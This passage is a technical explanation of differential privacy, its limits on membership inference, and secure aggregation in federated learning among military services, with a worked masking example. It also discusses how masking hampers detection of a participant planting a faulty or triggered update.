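Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results O,

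P(M(D) in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in O) + δ

A small ε means training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without the record, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each example can affect an update and adding random noise.

The definition also limits membership inference. If an attacker's test wrongly flags 1% of records that were not in the training data, it can correctly flag at most e^ε × 1% + δ of those that were. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) measured how much differential privacy reduced accuracy on handwritten digits, with δ at 0.00001. The table combines those results with this limit.

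| ε | Accuracy | Most present records the attacker can flag |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy guarantee | 98.3% | No limit |
| 8 | 97% | No limit |
| 2 | 95% | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1.6% |

Strong protection lowered accuracy by about 8 points. The guarantee that lowered it by about 1 point does not restrict this attacker, although real attacks usually achieve less than the definition permits. On small colour photographs, which are harder to classify, accuracy fell by about 7 points even with ε at 8. Training methods have improved since 2016, but developers still have to give up some accuracy for privacy.

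The guarantee applies to single records, which may not be what an armed force wants to hide. If a secret airfield appears in ten images, the ε for all ten together is ten times as large, so 0.5 becomes 5 and the limit in the example disappears. The noise also tends to reduce accuracy most on rare classes, because their few examples have little influence on the model even without it. A detector could lose much of its accuracy on a rare but important type of launcher while still detecting lorries as well as before.

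### Hiding updates and inspecting them

Secure aggregation lets a coordinator add up participants' updates without seeing any of them individually. In the earlier example of federated averaging, the army, navy and air force contribute 0.30, 0.24 and 0.02 to a shared weight of 0.56. Suppose each pair of services first agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 7 for the army and navy, 2 for the army and air force, and 4 for the navy and air force, the coordinator receives 9.30, −2.76 and −5.98. It learns nothing useful from any one of these, but the secret numbers cancel when it adds them, leaving 0.56. Real systems use large random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that the coordinator can't infer anything about a contribution from the size of its masked value.

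The main drawbacks are the extra messages and the need for a way to recover when a participant loses its connection, since its secret numbers then no longer cancel out. The method also doesn't hide the total, so with two participants, each can subtract its own update to see the other's, and with three, two could work together to uncover the third's. The final model can still leak training data, so a coalition worried about that also needs differential privacy.

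Secure aggregation makes it harder to find a participant who is planting a fault, because the coordinator can examine only the total of the updates. If it could see each update, it could investigate any that was unusually large or pointed in a different direction from the others. Testing the combined model would catch a crude attack that lowers ordinary accuracy, but not a hidden trigger.

Some checks are possible even when the coordinator can't see individual updates. Participants can prove cryptographically that their updates stay below a size limit, although this takes more computing power and a small harmful update could still pass. A coordinator with 30 participants could divide them into six groups, see only each group's total, and investigate any group that stands out. Three services or allies are too few for this, so they have to decide whether they are more worried about the coordinator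 learning about their data or about a member corrupting the model. If they can agree on a coordinator cleared to see everyone's data, they can send it readable updates over encrypted links, which allows better inspection.
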